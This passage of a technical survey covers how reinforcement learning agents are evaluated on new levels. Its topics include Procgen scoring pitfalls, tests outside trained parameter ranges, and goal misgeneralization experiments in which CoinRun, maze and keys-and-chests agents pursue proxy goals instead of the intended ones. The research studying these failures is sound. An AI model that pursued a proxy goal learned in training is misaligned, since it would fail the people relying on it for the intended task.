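The other explanation involves duplicate actions. Miner has three actions that all move the agent left. Suppose an agent gives each of these a probability of 0.2 and gives "up" 0.4. Its total probability of moving left is 0.6, but its single most probable action is "up". Keshari tested this explanation by adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing the best. The Miner agents' average fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and the average in Heist did not improve either. This makes the first explanation more likely, but doesn't prove it.

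Duplicate actions also distort policy entropy, a common diagnostic that measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions. High entropy can make an agent look as if it has not learned what to do. Under cutoffs that Keshari chose, the policy's entropy was a reason for doubt in six of the eight games, but in four of those six the sampled scores were clearly above chance. Between 32% and 66% of the entropy in each game came from choices among actions with the same effect.

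The action rule also matters when reading published results. Keshari audited twelve codebases, eleven of which test on held-out levels. Only two of those eleven set the rule deliberately, and six report a running average collected during training, which mixes several versions of the policy. Keshari found no codebase that measured training and test returns in different ways, and does not claim that any published number is wrong.

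*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) takes its main Procgen scores from the 200 training levels, with the agent always taking its most probable action. Those scores may be useful for comparing training methods, but they don't measure generalization to new levels.

### Small gaps between poor scores

Cobbe and colleagues noticed that in some Procgen games their trained agents, like random agents, had a small gap only because they did badly on both sets of levels.

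Keshari's BossFight results show that the gap between training and held-out scores can be misleading. Agents with the standard network averaged 0.42 on the training levels and 0.37 on held-out ones, a gap of 0.05. Agents with the other design averaged 2.98 and 2.35, a gap of 0.62. Despite their larger gap, the agents with the other design scored about six times as much on the held-out levels as those with the standard network, which were close to random play (0.09).

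The gap can also grow while the held-out score improves, so the held-out score itself is needed to tell whether an agent got better or worse on new levels. With the longer of Keshari's two training setups, the StarPilot held-out score rose from 18.35 to 27.87, but the gap rose from about zero to 2.11 because the score on training levels rose even more. In FruitBot, the gap grew from 1.22 to 5.92 while the held-out score fell slightly, from 22.89 to 20.96.

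### Where Procgen scores stand

To average over games with different scoring, researchers usually rescale each return R:

R_norm = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min).

Cobbe and colleagues set R_min to the score of a trained blind agent, and R_max to either the highest possible score or an estimate of the best achievable one. For Heist in easy mode, these constants are 3.5 and 10, so the held-out score of 2.88 in Keshari's table gives a normalized score of −0.10.

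Two recent papers that train on 200 easy levels for 25 million steps report test scores of about 0.4:

- Klein, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used networks that represent game states in a curved space suited to branching structures. Their interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results, was 0.40. Their best comparison agent with ordinary geometry reached 0.35.
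- *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* reports a mean of 0.40, against 0.33 for PPO. The interquartile means were 0.39 and 0.27. Its method improved most in games with frequent rewards, such as BigFish, while Chaser, Heist and Maze remained difficult.

These agents cover roughly two fifths of the distance between a blind agent's score and a near-perfect one. They had small networks and trained briefly on few levels, so their results don't show the limit of what reinforcement learning can do. By 2020, Cobbe and colleagues had trained PPO agents for 8 billion steps in StarPilot and FruitBot and judged them very close to optimal.

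The 2020 competition shows how much of the difficulty comes from the small number of levels. Agents trained for 8 million steps in each game. With 200 training levels, the winning team scored 0.608 and the organisers' PPO baseline scored 0.200. With unlimited levels, they scored 0.768 and 0.370, so the restriction lowered their scores by about 0.16 and 0.17 respectively. Mohanty and colleagues included four extra games hidden from the entrants and took each team's best result from three trials, so these scores are not directly comparable with the recent 0.40.

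Other papers use scales that make it hard to compare a score with random play. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides each score by PPO's average score in the same game. If PPO performed as it did in Keshari's longer Heist runs, random play would score 3.15 / 3.00 = 1.05 on this scale and appear 5% better than PPO.

Small test sets also make scores imprecise. *PlayTrain* (2026), which presents a system for training agents on games written by language models, reports returns averaged over only 8 held-out levels. For returns between 0 and 1, the Hoeffding interval for one agent on 8 levels is about ±0.48, which covers almost the whole scale.

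### What a good score supports

Suppose a researcher fixes a policy and its action rule, tests it on a thousand new levels, and finds an average return close to the maximum and far above that of a blind agent. This is strong evidence that the agent will do about as well, on average, on further levels from the same generator with the same settings. Sometimes that is all anyone needs to know. For example, if a game studio ships the generator with its game and wants a computer-controlled player for the generated levels, J_p is the right quantity to measure.

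The score is an average over levels, so a success rate of 95% could mean a 5% risk of failure on every level or certain failure on one level in twenty. For this reason, some researchers also report scores on the worst levels they sampled. The score also applies only to the kinds of levels the generator produces. The best CoinRun agents solved 98.3% of unseen levels, but the coin was at the far right in all of them, so the score doesn't measure what the agents would do if the coin were elsewhere.

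## Shortcuts that no test from the same generator can reveal

Testing CoinRun agents on more seeds would not show how they behave when the coin is moved, because no seed generates a level with a moved coin. This generalizes to other generators and policies by a short argument.

### Two policies that act alike on every level from p

Suppose policies π and π′ choose each action with the same probability in every situation that either can reach on the levels p produces. Then J_p(π) = J_p(π′), and their scores on any number of held-out seeds have the same probability distribution.

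To prove this, take any level c with p(c) > 0. Both policies face the same distribution of starting states. Suppose that after t steps every possible history of states, actions and rewards has the same probability under both policies. Both then choose the next action with the same probabilities, and the level's rules give the same distribution over next states and rewards. So the histories also match after t + 1 steps and, by induction, to the end of the episode. Therefore R(π, c) = R(π′, c) on every level the generator can produce, and the averages over p are equal. Because the full distribution of returns matches on each level, no statistical analysis of the scores can do better than guessing which policy produced them, however many seeds the tester uses.

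The policies can differ in any way on other levels, like the earlier two agents, one of which fetched any key and the other only red things. The same can happen in the toy game because the exit is always on the right-hand edge. Suppose one agent takes the key and goes to the exit wherever it is, while another takes the key and searches for the exit only along that edge. The two agents make the same moves on every level from the generator. If someone moves the exit to the left-hand edge, the first agent might still solve 98% of levels, while the second would solve almost none.

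The second agent relies on a shortcut, a regularity that earns reward on the training distribution but is not the intended task. Both agents earn the same reward on this generator, so training on it gives no reason to prefer either. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general case, in which two settings of a network's parameters do equally well in training but differ on the test data. Which one training finds depends on chance and on the network's inductive biases, its built-in tendencies to learn some solutions more readily than others.

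### Failures on rare levels

A weaker result holds when the generator does produce the revealing levels, but rarely. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that two policies act alike except on a class B of levels with total probability ε. Then

|J_p(π) − J_p(π′)| = |Σ_{c∈B} p(c)(R(π, c) − R(π′, c))| ≤ ε.

Failing on every level in B therefore lowers the average return by at most ε. If the toy generator put the exit on the left once in a thousand levels, an agent that always failed there would lose at most 0.001 from its average return. A test on 1,000 held-out levels would have a 37% chance of including no such level, and it would take about 3,000 levels to have a 95% chance of including one. Even then, one more failure would be hard to notice in an agent that already fails on 2% of ordinary levels.

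Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a related theorem about training. They consider a proxy goal that usually calls for the same behaviour as the true goal. A level is "distinguishing" if a policy can pursue the proxy perfectly there and still fall more than C short of the best true return. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in later use. Suppose training guarantees only that the policy's average return is within ε of the best possible. If α ≤ ε, some policy meets that standard, pursues the proxy perfectly in later use, and falls more than βC short of the best true return there. The theorem does not show that a real learning algorithm would find such a policy.

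### CoinRun with the coin moved

Experiments show that real algorithms find such policies. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used PPO to train agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million steps, with the coin always at the end of the level. When they then moved the coin to random reachable positions, the agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. An agent that died or got stuck would instead show a failure of capability.

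A raw score can understate the problem, because the coin often lies in the agent's path. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a similar agent and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, while a script that chose at random among three rightward moves collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

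Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm, about 100 million training levels and ten training runs. When they made the moved coin invisible, the average reward barely changed, which suggests that the agents had been hitting the coin by accident.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the actor, the part of the PPO-trained network that chooses actions, and the critic, the part that predicts future reward. The critic predicted much higher reward at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic gave its highest values just in front of the wall, but the actor walked through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. A single training run had apparently produced two shortcuts, "reach the wall" in the critic and "move right" in the actor, both of which lead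 to the coin on ordinary levels.

### Cheese, gems and keys

Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in other modified Procgen games. In Maze, where a mouse searches for cheese, they trained agents with the cheese always in the upper right corner, then tested them with the cheese placed anywhere in the maze. The agents ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

In a second version, the goal during training was a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so the agent could not learn to find it by position. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting cases where it had to pass through the line to reach the gem. The training reward fits "go to yellow things" and "go to lines" equally well, so choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designers wanted the agent to go to lines.

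In the third game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. Collecting keys had never earned a reward in itself, but keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was most of what the agent needed to do.

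Even the length of an episode can hide a shortcut. Shah and colleagues built a small game in which apples give a reward, monsters give a penalty, and shields destroy monsters on contact. They trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In episodes of 200 steps, that agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes. Tests on new seeds with the same 25-step limit would not have revealed the difference.

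Researchers designed most of these experiments to produce the failure, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that such examples provide little evidence of how common it is. They also report a case that nobody had designed for this purpose. An agent from another project had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order, in a world where an expert partner often demonstrated that order. When they replaced the expert with a partner that chose a wrong order, the agent followed it and scored far worse than a random policy. It kept following even though its observations included its own negative rewards.

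### Which kind of diversity

One reply is that these are flaws of particular generators and more diverse levels would fix them. The evidence mostly supports this for shortcuts that someone has already identified. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for the coin, and more randomisation helped further. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect coins placed anywhere in the level.

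The 2% result is surprising because an agent that always runs right loses so little reward. If it misses about 41% of moved coins, as in the test by Armstrong and colleagues, moving 2% of the coins lowers its return by less than 1%. That loss was apparently enough for training to correct the behaviour over 200 million steps. But a test on 1,000 held-out levels, with a Hoeffding interval of about ±0.043, could not reliably detect it.

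Varying other features of the levels did not help, however. The 100,000 levels in one study and the 100 million in the other had different layouts and obstacles, but the coin was at the end of every one. Adding seeds gives a better sample of p without changing p. To remove the shortcut, a designer has to realise that the coin's position matters and change the generator.

Shah and colleagues see a core difficulty in anticipating every relevant kind of diversity before an agent is in use. In the toy game, a careful designer might randomise the grid size, the key colour and which edge has the exit, but overlook that every level has exactly one key. The new generator rules out shortcuts based on the features that now vary, but it defines a new distribution p with its own fixed features, and the indistinguishability result applies to that p too.

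Some variation in the right feature may also be too little. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained sets of agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the upper right corner, and enlarged the region from one set to the next. Agents trained with larger regions did better on mazes with the cheese anywhere, but agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because the corner was by then an unreliable guide to the cheese.

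### How many revealing levels training needs

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how common distinguishing levels must be before ordinary training learns the true goal. They built three grid games based on those of Langosco and colleagues: one where the cheese is usually in the top left corner, one where it usually lies on a dish, and a version of keys and chests. They varied the share α of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. They generated new levels throughout training, so memorising a small training set cannot explain the results.

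With ordinary training, agents in the corner game and in keys and chests pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of the training levels distinguished it from the right one. In the dish game, 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

In both cheese games, the agents did well on non-distinguishing levels at every value of α. At α = 1% in the corner game, the shortcut could lower the score on held-out levels from the same mixture by at most 0.01, so an agent with the wrong goal would look nearly perfect.

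Longer training helped only slightly. In the dish game with α = 0.1%, agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million steps. When distinguishing levels were even rarer, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training worked less well than 200 million steps of most of the alternative methods below.

Making the proxy more prominent in the input also made the shortcut much more likely, although the task was the same. The network receives each level as a stack of grids, and in the main experiments six of these grids showed the dish and only one showed the cheese. When a single grid showed the dish, ordinary training was fairly robust even at small values of α.

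### Training on levels with high regret

As a remedy, the same paper proposes minimax regret training, which does not require knowing the shortcut in advance. Ordinary training maximises the average return over p, so it gives rare levels little weight. Minimax regret training instead looks for the policy that minimises the largest regret on any level, where regret is the best possible return on that level minus the policy's return.

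In theory, this gives a strong guarantee. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal on every level, so its maximum regret is 0. A policy whose maximum regret is within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on every level, and so on average over any distribution of those levels. The guarantee covers only levels that the designers' format can describe, and it assumes that the reward is correct on all of them.

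Practical methods approximate this by storing levels on which the agent's regret seems high and training on those. One method, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the stored levels. In the main experiments, the edits could move walls but not the cheese, so ACCEL could make variants of distinguishing levels it had already found but could not turn other levels into distinguishing ones.

In the corner game, all the regret-based methods learned the true goal at α = 1%, where ordinary training failed. When ACCEL was given the exact best return for each level, it was robust in all three games at every positive α, down to 1 in 100,000. But an exact solver is rarely available. When ACCEL estimated the best return from the agent's own past successes, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys and chests game, because the agent rarely happened to get a high return in the levels that mattered.

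With no distinguishing levels, ACCEL succeeded only when the researchers allowed edits that could create them, such as moving the cheese. With this remedy, researchers don't need to know that the cheese's position is a shortcut, but they still need a level format in which the cheese can move.

### Correcting an agent after training

Other remedies start from an agent that has already learned the shortcut. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask an expert for its next action when it seemed uncertain. The expert was a second agent trained on levels with moved coins. Help raised the score, but when requests were based on uncertainty about the next action, the agent mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, and about as well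 as asking based on a detector of unusual observations.

The researchers then trained a separate network, on the test levels themselves, to determine when to trigger a request for help. Given the game's images, it triggered a request 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. Given only the agent's internal features, it triggered requests less often with the coin visible (6.1%) than without it (13.4%). Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. If so, a method that monitors only this state cannot detect that the coin has moved.

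Armstrong and colleagues at Aligned AI used a proprietary method called ACE. Their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins and no rewards, and the method produced two hypotheses about what the original reward was for. A person looked at an example image for each hypothesis and chose the right one. After further training on that hypothesis, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. Without the human choice, an agent that pursued both hypotheses reached 65.42%. The method needs very little human feedback, but it needs levels in which the coin has moved.

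### Predicting which shortcut an agent will learn

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied which goal a network is likely to adopt when several are consistent with its training. They trained agents in generated 8 by 8 mazes. In each training stage, the agent had to reach one of 12 kinds of object, such as a red cross, made from three colours and four shapes. Of the 108 agents in the main analysis, 12 trained on one goal and 96 on two goals in succession. Brown and Young then placed pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which one each agent reached first. They added one colour and two shapes for these tests, which gave 276 different pairs, and ran 100 episodes for each pair.

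The agents' choices were largely predictable. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent using three quarters of the pairs, and these scores predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues saw with the yellow gem. The relative influence of shape and colour also varied with the training goal. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to other red objects, while one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

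Earlier training also affected what agents valued. Agents that first learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still valued blue things and diamonds more than agents trained only on the red cross did. So two agents can finish training on the same levels with the same reward and still treat other objects differently because their earlier training differed.

Brown and Young built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its sequence of training goals. It has 57 fitted parameters shared across 298 agents, including some trained with a distracting second object in the maze. The model predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of clear cases. A version fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted the choices of two-stage agents much better than a uniform guess. The study used one network design, one learning algorithm and one training run per sequence of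 goals, so its particular findings about colour and shape may not hold elsewhere. Brown and Young fitted the parameters using tests with pairs of objects that the agents had mostly never met in training, and new mazes containing only the usual goal would not have shown which object an agent preferred.

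## Test levels outside the trained parameter ranges

Researchers had to change CoinRun's generator to move the coin. Other generators have settings for this kind of change, so a tester can directly set the strength of gravity, the number of enemies or the colour of the walls, and leave the rest of the level to the seed. Kirk and colleagues call such environments controllable. Named parameters let the tester say in what respect a level is new and by how much, while seeds alone establish only that it is new. To get the same information in an environment controlled only by seeds, someone would have to label the generated levels or analyse the generator's code.

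When a parameter is a quantity or count, its values have an order, so a tester can go beyond the trained range or leave out values in the middle of the range during training and test on those. Other parameters, such as colour, have no order, and each value either appeared in training or did not.

### Friction and gravity

Kirk and colleagues illustrate the possible tests with a simulated world that has two parameters, friction and gravity. In each training level, one parameter is set to 1 and the other is between 0.5 and 1. On a graph of friction against gravity, the training levels lie along two adjacent sides of a square.

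| Test setting (friction, gravity) | What is new | Type of test |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | Neither value nor their combination | Interpolation |
| (0.5, 0.9) or (0.5, 0.5) | Only the combination | Combinatorial interpolation |
| (0.2, 0.5) | Friction is below its range | Extrapolation on one factor |
| (1.1, 1.5) | Both values are above their ranges | Extrapolation on both factors |

Their formal definition of combinatorial interpolation doesn't quite match these examples. It uses the convex hull of the training settings, which here is a triangle containing only settings where friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5. Both examples fall outside it, since 0.5 + 0.9 is 1.4. The examples do fit a simpler rule, that training included each value but not the combination.

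The training levels cover only two sides of the square, so the agent never trains on low friction and low gravity together and has no direct evidence of how they combine. If training had varied friction and gravity independently, the training levels would have filled the square and left no unseen combinations inside it.

Whether a test counts as extrapolation also depends on which quantities the tester uses to describe the levels. A block sliding on a flat floor slows down at a rate proportional to friction times gravity, and in training this product is always between 0.5 and 1. If friction and gravity are both 0.5, each value is within its training range, but the product is 0.25, far below its range. If friction is 1.1 and gravity is 0.8, friction is out of range, but the product is a typical 0.88. An agent that slides blocks might therefore do better on the second setting, even though only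 that one counts as extrapolation when friction and gravity are considered separately.

### The toy generator with its settings exposed

The toy generator draws its wall probability w from the range 0 to 0.3. Suppose a tester can now set w, the grid size and the key colour.

- If training leaves out values of w between 0.1 and 0.2, a test at w = 0.15 is interpolation.
- If training has red keys only in sparse grids and blue keys only in crowded ones, a red key in a crowded grid is combinatorial interpolation.
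- With the original training settings, a test at w = 0.4 is extrapolation on one factor.
- A 15 by 15 grid with w = 0.4 and a green key is extrapolation on all three.

At w = 0.4, a grid has about 32 walls on average before the generator discards unsolvable grids. Under the original settings, the generator places that many walls in fewer than one in 300 levels, so an agent trained on 200 levels has probably seen at most one such grid.

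Moving further from the trained range does not always make the game harder. At w = 0.9, the generator discards nearly every grid, and in most of the rest the agent, the key and the exit are only a few steps apart. An agent could easily score higher there than at w = 0.4.

Kirk and colleagues nevertheless propose a rough order of difficulty, from easiest to hardest: interpolation on an ordered parameter, new combinations involving an unordered parameter, extrapolation on an ordered parameter, and extrapolation on an unordered parameter. In the toy game, this order would be w = 0.15, the red key in a crowded grid, w = 0.4, and the green key. They also expect a test to be harder when more parameters are out of range, and easier when training covers a wider range or more levels. The order can fail. For example, a green key adds no difficulty for an agent that sees no colours.

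### Control tasks with altered physics

*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) compared interpolation and extrapolation in six control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Each task had two or three adjustable physical parameters and came in three versions. The default version fixed every parameter, the random version drew each one from a range around its default, and the extreme version drew each one from two ranges, one below the random range and one above it. In the Pendulum task, for example, length and mass were both 1 in the default version, between 0.75 and 1.25 in the random version, and either 0.5 to 0.75 or 1.25 to 1.5 in the extreme version.

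The researchers trained each agent for 15,000 episodes and tested it on 1,000. The table gives average success rates across the six tasks for agents with simple feed-forward networks. A2C is another standard learning method. EPOpt is designed for robustness and, after an initial phase, trains only on the worst 10% of episodes.

| Method | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
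| PPO | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| A2C | 78% | 77% | 64% |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85% | 85% | 59% |

The averages combine tasks with very different results. On the pole-balancing task, A2C scored 100% on interpolation and 94% on extrapolation. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, PPO scored 86% in the default version, 40% on interpolation and 10% on extrapolation. EPOpt helped PPO overall, but A2C combined with EPOpt usually failed to learn even the default version.

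The "interpolation" column comes from agents trained and tested on the random version. This is an in-distribution test, much like testing on unseen seeds after training on an unlimited supply of levels.

The "extrapolation" column is harder to interpret. It is the geometric mean (the cube root of the product) of three success rates: training on default and testing on random, training on default and testing on extreme, and training on random and testing on extreme. Only the last measures performance outside a range the agent trained on. Suppose one agent has success rates of 50%, 25% and 80%, and another has 50%, 50% and 40%. Both get an extrapolation score of 46%, although the first succeeds twice as often outside the range it trained on.

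Packer and colleagues also chose the ranges by hand so that agents trained on the default version would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one. Two of the three success rates in the extrapolation score were low by design, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the size of the drop.

The extreme version puts every parameter out of range at once. Three parameters, each below, inside or above its trained range, give 27 regions. Training on the random version covers one of them, and the extreme test covers eight. Neither covers the other 18, where only one or two parameters are out of range, so the results cannot show which parameter caused a failure.

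### A new visual theme

Juliani, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *Obstacle Tower*, tested agents on new seeds alone, then on new seeds with a new visual theme, which is an unordered parameter. In this three-dimensional game, the agent climbs a tower floor by floor, finding keys, solving puzzles and avoiding hazards. The seed determines the floor layouts, and the theme determines the textures and object shapes. The researchers trained agents on 100 seeds with two themes, Ancient and Moorish, then tested them on five new seeds, and on new seeds with a third theme, Industrial.

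Fifteen employees of the company that built the game also took the test, after five minutes of practice. The table shows the average number of floors solved. Rainbow is a learning method in the same family as DQN.

| Player | Familiar tower | New seeds | New seeds and new theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 4.8 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| PPO | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| People | 15.2 | 15.6 | 9.3 |

Rainbow's score fell by 1.4 floors on new seeds and by another 2.6 when the theme was also new, so a test on new seeds alone would have missed most of the drop. The PPO agent scored so low to begin with that its score could not fall much.

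People also solved fewer floors with the new theme, so the Industrial towers may be harder. But people kept about 60% of their new-seed score, while Rainbow kept about 24%. Part of this difference must come from what people already know about doors and keys.

These numbers come from a narrow test. Locked doors first appear on floor 5, and the agents trained on many towers never learned to deal with them, so all their scores come from the easiest floors. The agents also trained on only two themes, which gave them little reason to ignore textures, and were tested on only one new one. The result shows that a new theme can make scores collapse, but gives little idea of how often it would.

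### Larger mazes and mazes with loops

A model can extrapolate well on one parameter and fail on another. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) shows this in two networks from earlier work, DT-Net and PI-Net. Each takes a picture of a maze with the start and goal marked and produces a picture of the path, rather than moving through the maze as a reinforcement learning agent would. Both networks apply the same block of layers repeatedly, so they can run for longer on larger mazes.

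Both networks had trained only on mazes of 9 by 9 pixels. With 3,000 repetitions, DT-Net solved every test maze up to 99 by 99, a size with 100 times as many junctions as the training mazes. PI-Net did almost as well up to 59 by 59, but its accuracy declined on larger mazes.

The training mazes also all started in a dead end and had no loops. When the start had several open neighbours, DT-Net's accuracy on 9 by 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, and PI-Net's from 100% to 94%. When extra gaps in the walls created loops, the accuracy of both networks dropped sharply, and more repetitions did not help. DT-Net could solve a maze of 99 by 99 pixels but often failed on a 9 by 9 maze with an extra corridor.

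Dead-end filling, an old maze-solving method, explains much of this. It repeatedly blocks off dead ends, including any new ones this creates, until only the route from start to goal is left. It works on loop-free mazes of any size but leaves loops in place, because a loop has no dead end. DT-Net's output matched that of dead-end filling on 98.8% of 143,000 mazes that varied in size and number of loops, including many that both got wrong. The network had apparently learned a shortcut that gives the right answer on every training maze. However, DT-Net often fails when the start has several open neighbours, while dead-end filling still works there.

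Knutson and colleagues then trained new networks on 9 by 9 mazes with some loops. When they opened each remaining wall with a probability of 1%, which puts a loop in about 15% of mazes this size, DT-Net's overall accuracy on a mix of test mazes improved greatly. But as they added more loops to the training mazes, the networks became worse at extrapolating to larger mazes.

The results therefore depend heavily on which axes the tester varies. Earlier studies of these networks varied only maze size, and DT-Net was perfect by that measure. A tester can add axes, but each one multiplies the number of combinations to test.

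### Withheld card ranks

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used both a random hold-out and a parameter split in *LeAct*. They trained a language model to imitate programs that compute near-optimal strategies for simplified poker games. The model writes several explanations for each choice a program makes, then trains on the ones that make it more likely to reach that choice. They compared this method with plain imitation and with expert iteration, in which the model trains on its own best attempts.

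The random hold-out tested the models on 20,000 unseen situations from a game called Flop Hold'em. The parameter split used a version of Leduc Hold'em with ten card ranks. The models trained on ranks 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 and were tested on 3, 5, 7, 9 and jack. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the program's action probabilities and the model's, which is 0 for a perfect match.

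| Method | Flop Hold'em, random hold-out | Leduc, withheld ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 0.0145 | 2.110 |
| Expert iteration | 0.0053 | 2.071 |
| LeAct | 0.0019 | 0.716 |

If the paper uses natural logarithms, a divergence of 0.716 means that the model assigns the program's actions, on geometric average, about half the probability that the program assigns them. A divergence of 0.0019 means the model assigns 99.8% of the program's probability, and 2.071 means about 13%.

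The two columns come from different games, so they don't show that withholding ranks made the error hundreds of times larger. Yang and colleagues warn that such values are not comparable between games, and many decisions in Flop Hold'em are so easy that the average error is tiny.

The right baseline is the same Leduc game with no ranks withheld. The paper compares LeAct's 0.716 with 0.037 for this purpose, but it labels the first number as KL divergence and the second as exploitability, which measures how much a perfect opponent could gain against the model. These are different quantities, so the size of the drop is unclear. LeAct did best on both tests, and the paper describes LeAct's result on the withheld ranks as a less severe failure, not as clean transfer.

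The split is also less extreme than it sounds, because four of the five test ranks lie between trained ranks and only the jack lies beyond them. The type of generalization tested depends on how the model represents ranks, which the tester can't choose. If the model represents them as ordered numbers, the test is mostly interpolation, the easiest type in Kirk and colleagues' order. If it represents them as unrelated symbols, every test rank is a new value of an unordered parameter, which is the hardest type.

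Yang and colleagues used a third kind of split, by difficulty instead of by a parameter, for a simulated robot that stacks cubes. They held out 20 tasks that none of the three stronger models supplying the training examples had fully solved. LeAct placed 58% of the cubes correctly, up from 48% before this stage of training, while expert iteration fell to 44% and plain imitation to 40%.

### What the training data leave open

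Training data alone do not determine the right behaviour at a parameter value that never appeared in training. Kirk and colleagues think an agent also needs something else, such as experience of related environments, a network structure suited to the task, or an ability to adapt during the test.

In the maze experiments, training doesn't establish whether the task is to find any route or the shortest one, because the training mazes have no loops and each has exactly one route from start to goal. The two tasks differ in mazes with loops, where Knutson and colleagues count only a shortest route as correct. In one such maze, a network called IT-Net found a valid route of length 11, but this counted as a failure because the shortest had length 8.

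A network's design influences what it does on levels outside the trained range. Among the networks that Knutson and colleagues trained only on loop-free 9 by 9 mazes, DT-Net was perfect on larger mazes, while IT-Net did better than the others on mazes with loops. A test outside the trained range therefore measures how well the network's built-in tendencies suit the new levels. The result is useful, but it is specific to the network and the change tested.

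For small changes to a continuous parameter, a guarantee is sometimes possible. Let c and c′ be two levels with the same starting states and rewards, and suppose returns lie between 0 and 1. Suppose also that, for any state and action, the total variation distance between the two levels' next-state distributions is at most δ. If the policy takes L steps on average in level c, then

|R(π, c) − R(π, c′)| ≤ δL.

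We can see why by running both episodes side by side with matched random choices. As long as their histories are the same, the policy acts the same way in both, and each step separates them with probability at most δ. The probability that they ever separate is therefore at most δL, and their returns can differ only if the episodes separate.

Suppose that each move in the toy game fails with probability s, that training covered values of s up to 0.1, and that the agent takes 20 steps on average at s = 0.1. On the same level with s = 0.11, its success rate can be at most 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 lower. At s = 0.15, the bound is 1, so it allows any drop in success rate. The bound is also useless for most deterministic physics, because a slight change in friction slightly changes the next state every time, which makes δ equal to 1. It doesn't help with a green key either, because that isn't a small change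 from the training levels.

### Settings that may be impossible

A score at extreme settings can also be low because some levels are impossible to complete. In the toy game, a tester might enlarge the grid to 120 by 120 but keep the limit of 100 moves. If the key is in one of the 19 leftmost columns, carrying it to the exit takes more than 100 moves. About 16% of levels are impossible for this reason alone.

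An experiment by Liu and Chen (2026), in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, shows how large this problem could be. They trained a simulated two-legged robot to cross terrain defined by eight parameters, which control features such as gaps, stumps and stairs. Agents from four training methods solved 1%, 2%, 4% and 11% of 1,000 settings drawn uniformly from the whole parameter space. The same four methods solved between 95% and 99.4% of 1,000 random layouts in a maze task, where the parameters set only the placement of up to 60 blocks in a 15 by 15 room.

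Neither test held out a range of parameters, because training could reach the same settings. But the walking result shows how much a score can depend on where the designers set the limits. Liu and Chen describe most of the terrains as unsolvable for the trained policy, so it is unclear how many of them any controller could cross.

Packer and colleagues' tasks raise the same question. In one, a car had to reach a hilltop within 110 time steps whatever its mass and engine strength, which may be impossible for a heavy car with a weak engine. However, they also trained and tested agents on the extreme version. These agents' success shows roughly how much is achievable, which helps to separate difficulty from novelty, although the extrapolation score does not include it.

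A tester can also report success at each setting instead of a single average. Liu and Chen plotted the parameters of every terrain that each method's agents had solved. Their method's solutions covered a noticeably wider range of settings than those of the other three, and the plots show roughly how wide a gap or how high a stump each agent could clear.

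## Test levels with unseen rules

A level with stronger gravity or a larger grid still belongs to the same game. A tester can go further and replace one of the game's rules. Suppose the exit in the toy game starts open and picking up the key locks it permanently. The generator places everything as before, so seed 7 produces the same picture. An agent that learned to fetch the key and then go to the exit will fail almost every level, including the 200 layouts it trained on.

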